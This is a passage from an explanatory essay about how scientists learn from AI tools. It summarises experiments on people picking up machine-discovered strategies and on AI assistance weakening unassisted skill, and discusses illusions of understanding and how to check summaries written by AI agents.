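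Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran an experiment with a control group, which the chess study lacked. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through networks of linked nodes, where each link changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the +400 links later. The researchers expected participants to miss this strategy because people tend to avoid early losses.

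The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first-generation players were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. All other players were people. Each player after the first generation chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing the candidates' average scores but not which were programs. They watched and copied that player's moves, then tackled new networks alone.

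In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from them. In nine of the 15 groups with machines, people in the last generation still used it, though none of them had seen a machine play. In the other six, it spread to the second generation but later died out.

Brinkmann and colleagues also asked players to describe their strategy in writing. In the groups with machines, 30% to 50% of players in each later generation mentioned deliberately accepting losses. Almost nobody in the other groups did, except in the one group that had found the strategy. No player saw anyone else's description, so those who wrote about the strategy had worked out the principle from examples. Understanding the principle is closer to scientific understanding than knowing a correct chess move is, because someone who understands it knows what to do in any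 network of this kind and why an early loss is worth taking.

However, the principle can be stated in one sentence, and the researchers designed the task so that people could learn it. They say such a discovery will last only if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and can see that it works. Their example of a failure is AlphaFold, whose success has not yet given scientists new intuitions about protein folding, unlike AlphaGo's, which gave Go players new intuitions about the game.

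### When the AI gives the answer

Several experiments from 2026 let people use a general AI assistant, then tested them without it. The experiments covered ordinary skills rather than unknown science, but the results bear on how a scientist should question a model.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some participants access to GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the second experiment, which analyzed 585 people, the group given GPT-5, including anyone who didn't use it, solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. The first experiment found a larger gap, but weaker participants were more likely to drop out of the control group's results than the AI group's, and the second experiment corrected this flaw.

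The 71% covers people who used the assistant in very different ways. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved only 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who did not use the assistant solved 89%. These subgroups had scored similarly on a short test at the start, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences in their results may partly reflect motivation.

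Two other papers report similar correlations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse after losing it, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles independently gained more ability. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of games, with 139 and 111 participants. People later played better alone if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had given them the next move.

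Using an AI assistant does not always leave people worse off when they work without it. In a randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit carried over to a follow-up exercise without the assistant, mainly as a modest gain for people with less education. It found no evidence of harm in either education group, though it tested them only shortly afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that unassisted ability often stays flat or falls, and that the result depends heavily on how people interact with the AI.

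The biologist with the 20-gene model may learn more by predicting each answer before seeing it. A wrong prediction exposes a gap in the biologist's understanding to ask about next. In the apartment experiments, writing down a price first helped participants resist the pricing model's mistake. Nobody has shown that this habit helps scientists learn an unknown mechanism from a predictive model, but it would be inexpensive to test.

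### Feeling that one understands

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People can mistake being familiar with a device, or knowing that an explanation exists, for knowing how the device works.

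Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools make scientists vulnerable to illusions of this kind. They fear a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". A scientist who relies on a model that predicts well may mistake its success for their own understanding. Researchers who favour questions their AI tools can handle may also believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones those tools can test. A psychologist who tried out ideas only on Centaur, for instance, would neglect behaviour that does not fit into a written transcript.

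A neat explanation can make people think they understand something when they don't. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion essay in The Transmitter, argues that a good theory is short enough for people to simulate in their heads, and that simulating it produces the feeling of understanding. But people can simulate a wrong theory just as easily. For example, the rule "the cell grows when gene 4 is on" is simpler than the true rule, and a biologist who believes it would probably feel more certain.

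There are good replies to Messeri and Crockett. They base their argument on a survey of published work (about 100 documents, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*) and do not measure whether scientists who use AI understand less. People also overestimate what they have learned from textbooks and lectures, so the problem did not begin with AI. The experiments by Schut and colleagues and by Brinkmann and colleagues measured performance, which a mere feeling of understanding could not have improved.

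Given these replies, the illusion is a reason to test people rather than to avoid the tools. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lost some confidence just by trying to explain. The illusion is most dangerous where nobody asks for an explanation, because work done with AI can look the same whether or not the person has learned anything. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's performance with AI overestimated how they would do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one has gained the skill. It suggests that contests that forbid AI can help tell them apart.

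### When AI agents ask the questions

An AI agent could choose the queries for a scientist, run them on the predictive model, reject hypotheses and give the scientist a summary. Systems that revise psychological theories without human input already do much of this.

An agent could save a biologist a lot of time. In a few minutes, it could make the 42 queries on the 20-gene cell and then check the rule on 300 random cells. Finding the important combinations in a larger model may take 20,000 queries, too many for a person to make by hand. A scientist also does not have to repeat every step to understand the result. Physics students learn Newton's law without going through the records of planetary positions that came before it.

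The agent's summary, however, is a direct explanation, with the strengths and weaknesses of any other. If it reads "gene 4, and either 9 or 15", the biologist can predict new cells within seconds but cannot answer the question about food, because the rule does not mention a transporter or enzymes. They also do not know that the 42 queries establish the rule only if switching a gene on never stops growth. A biologist who had done the questioning would have chosen that assumption and would remember that the simpler hypothesis about gene 4 had failed. A good summary can include both points, but its reader cannot tell what else the agent left out.

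*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) distinguishes comprehension, the ability to explain a claim along with its assumptions, methods and limitations, from critical assessment, the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. A summary may be enough for comprehension but not for critical assessment, because the biologist might be able to repeat everything in it and still not know which experiment could prove the claim wrong.

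No single person understands the whole of a science, so it's unreasonable to expect every reader of a summary to pass a test on it, but somebody should be able to. The same paper warns that a scientific community can accumulate impressive knowledge while gradually losing the ability to understand or challenge it. If each biologist assumes that a colleague has checked the agent's reasoning, it may never be checked.

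The test is the same no matter who questioned the model. The biologist predicts new cases and explains the predictions without consulting the summary or the model. The agent could write the test, but it might leave out the same cases it missed when it questioned the model. A better test uses laboratory cells chosen by someone who has not seen the agent's queries. It checks both the agent's rule and the biologist's understanding of it. When a prediction fails, the biologist's reasons help to show whether the rule or the biologist's understanding was wrong.
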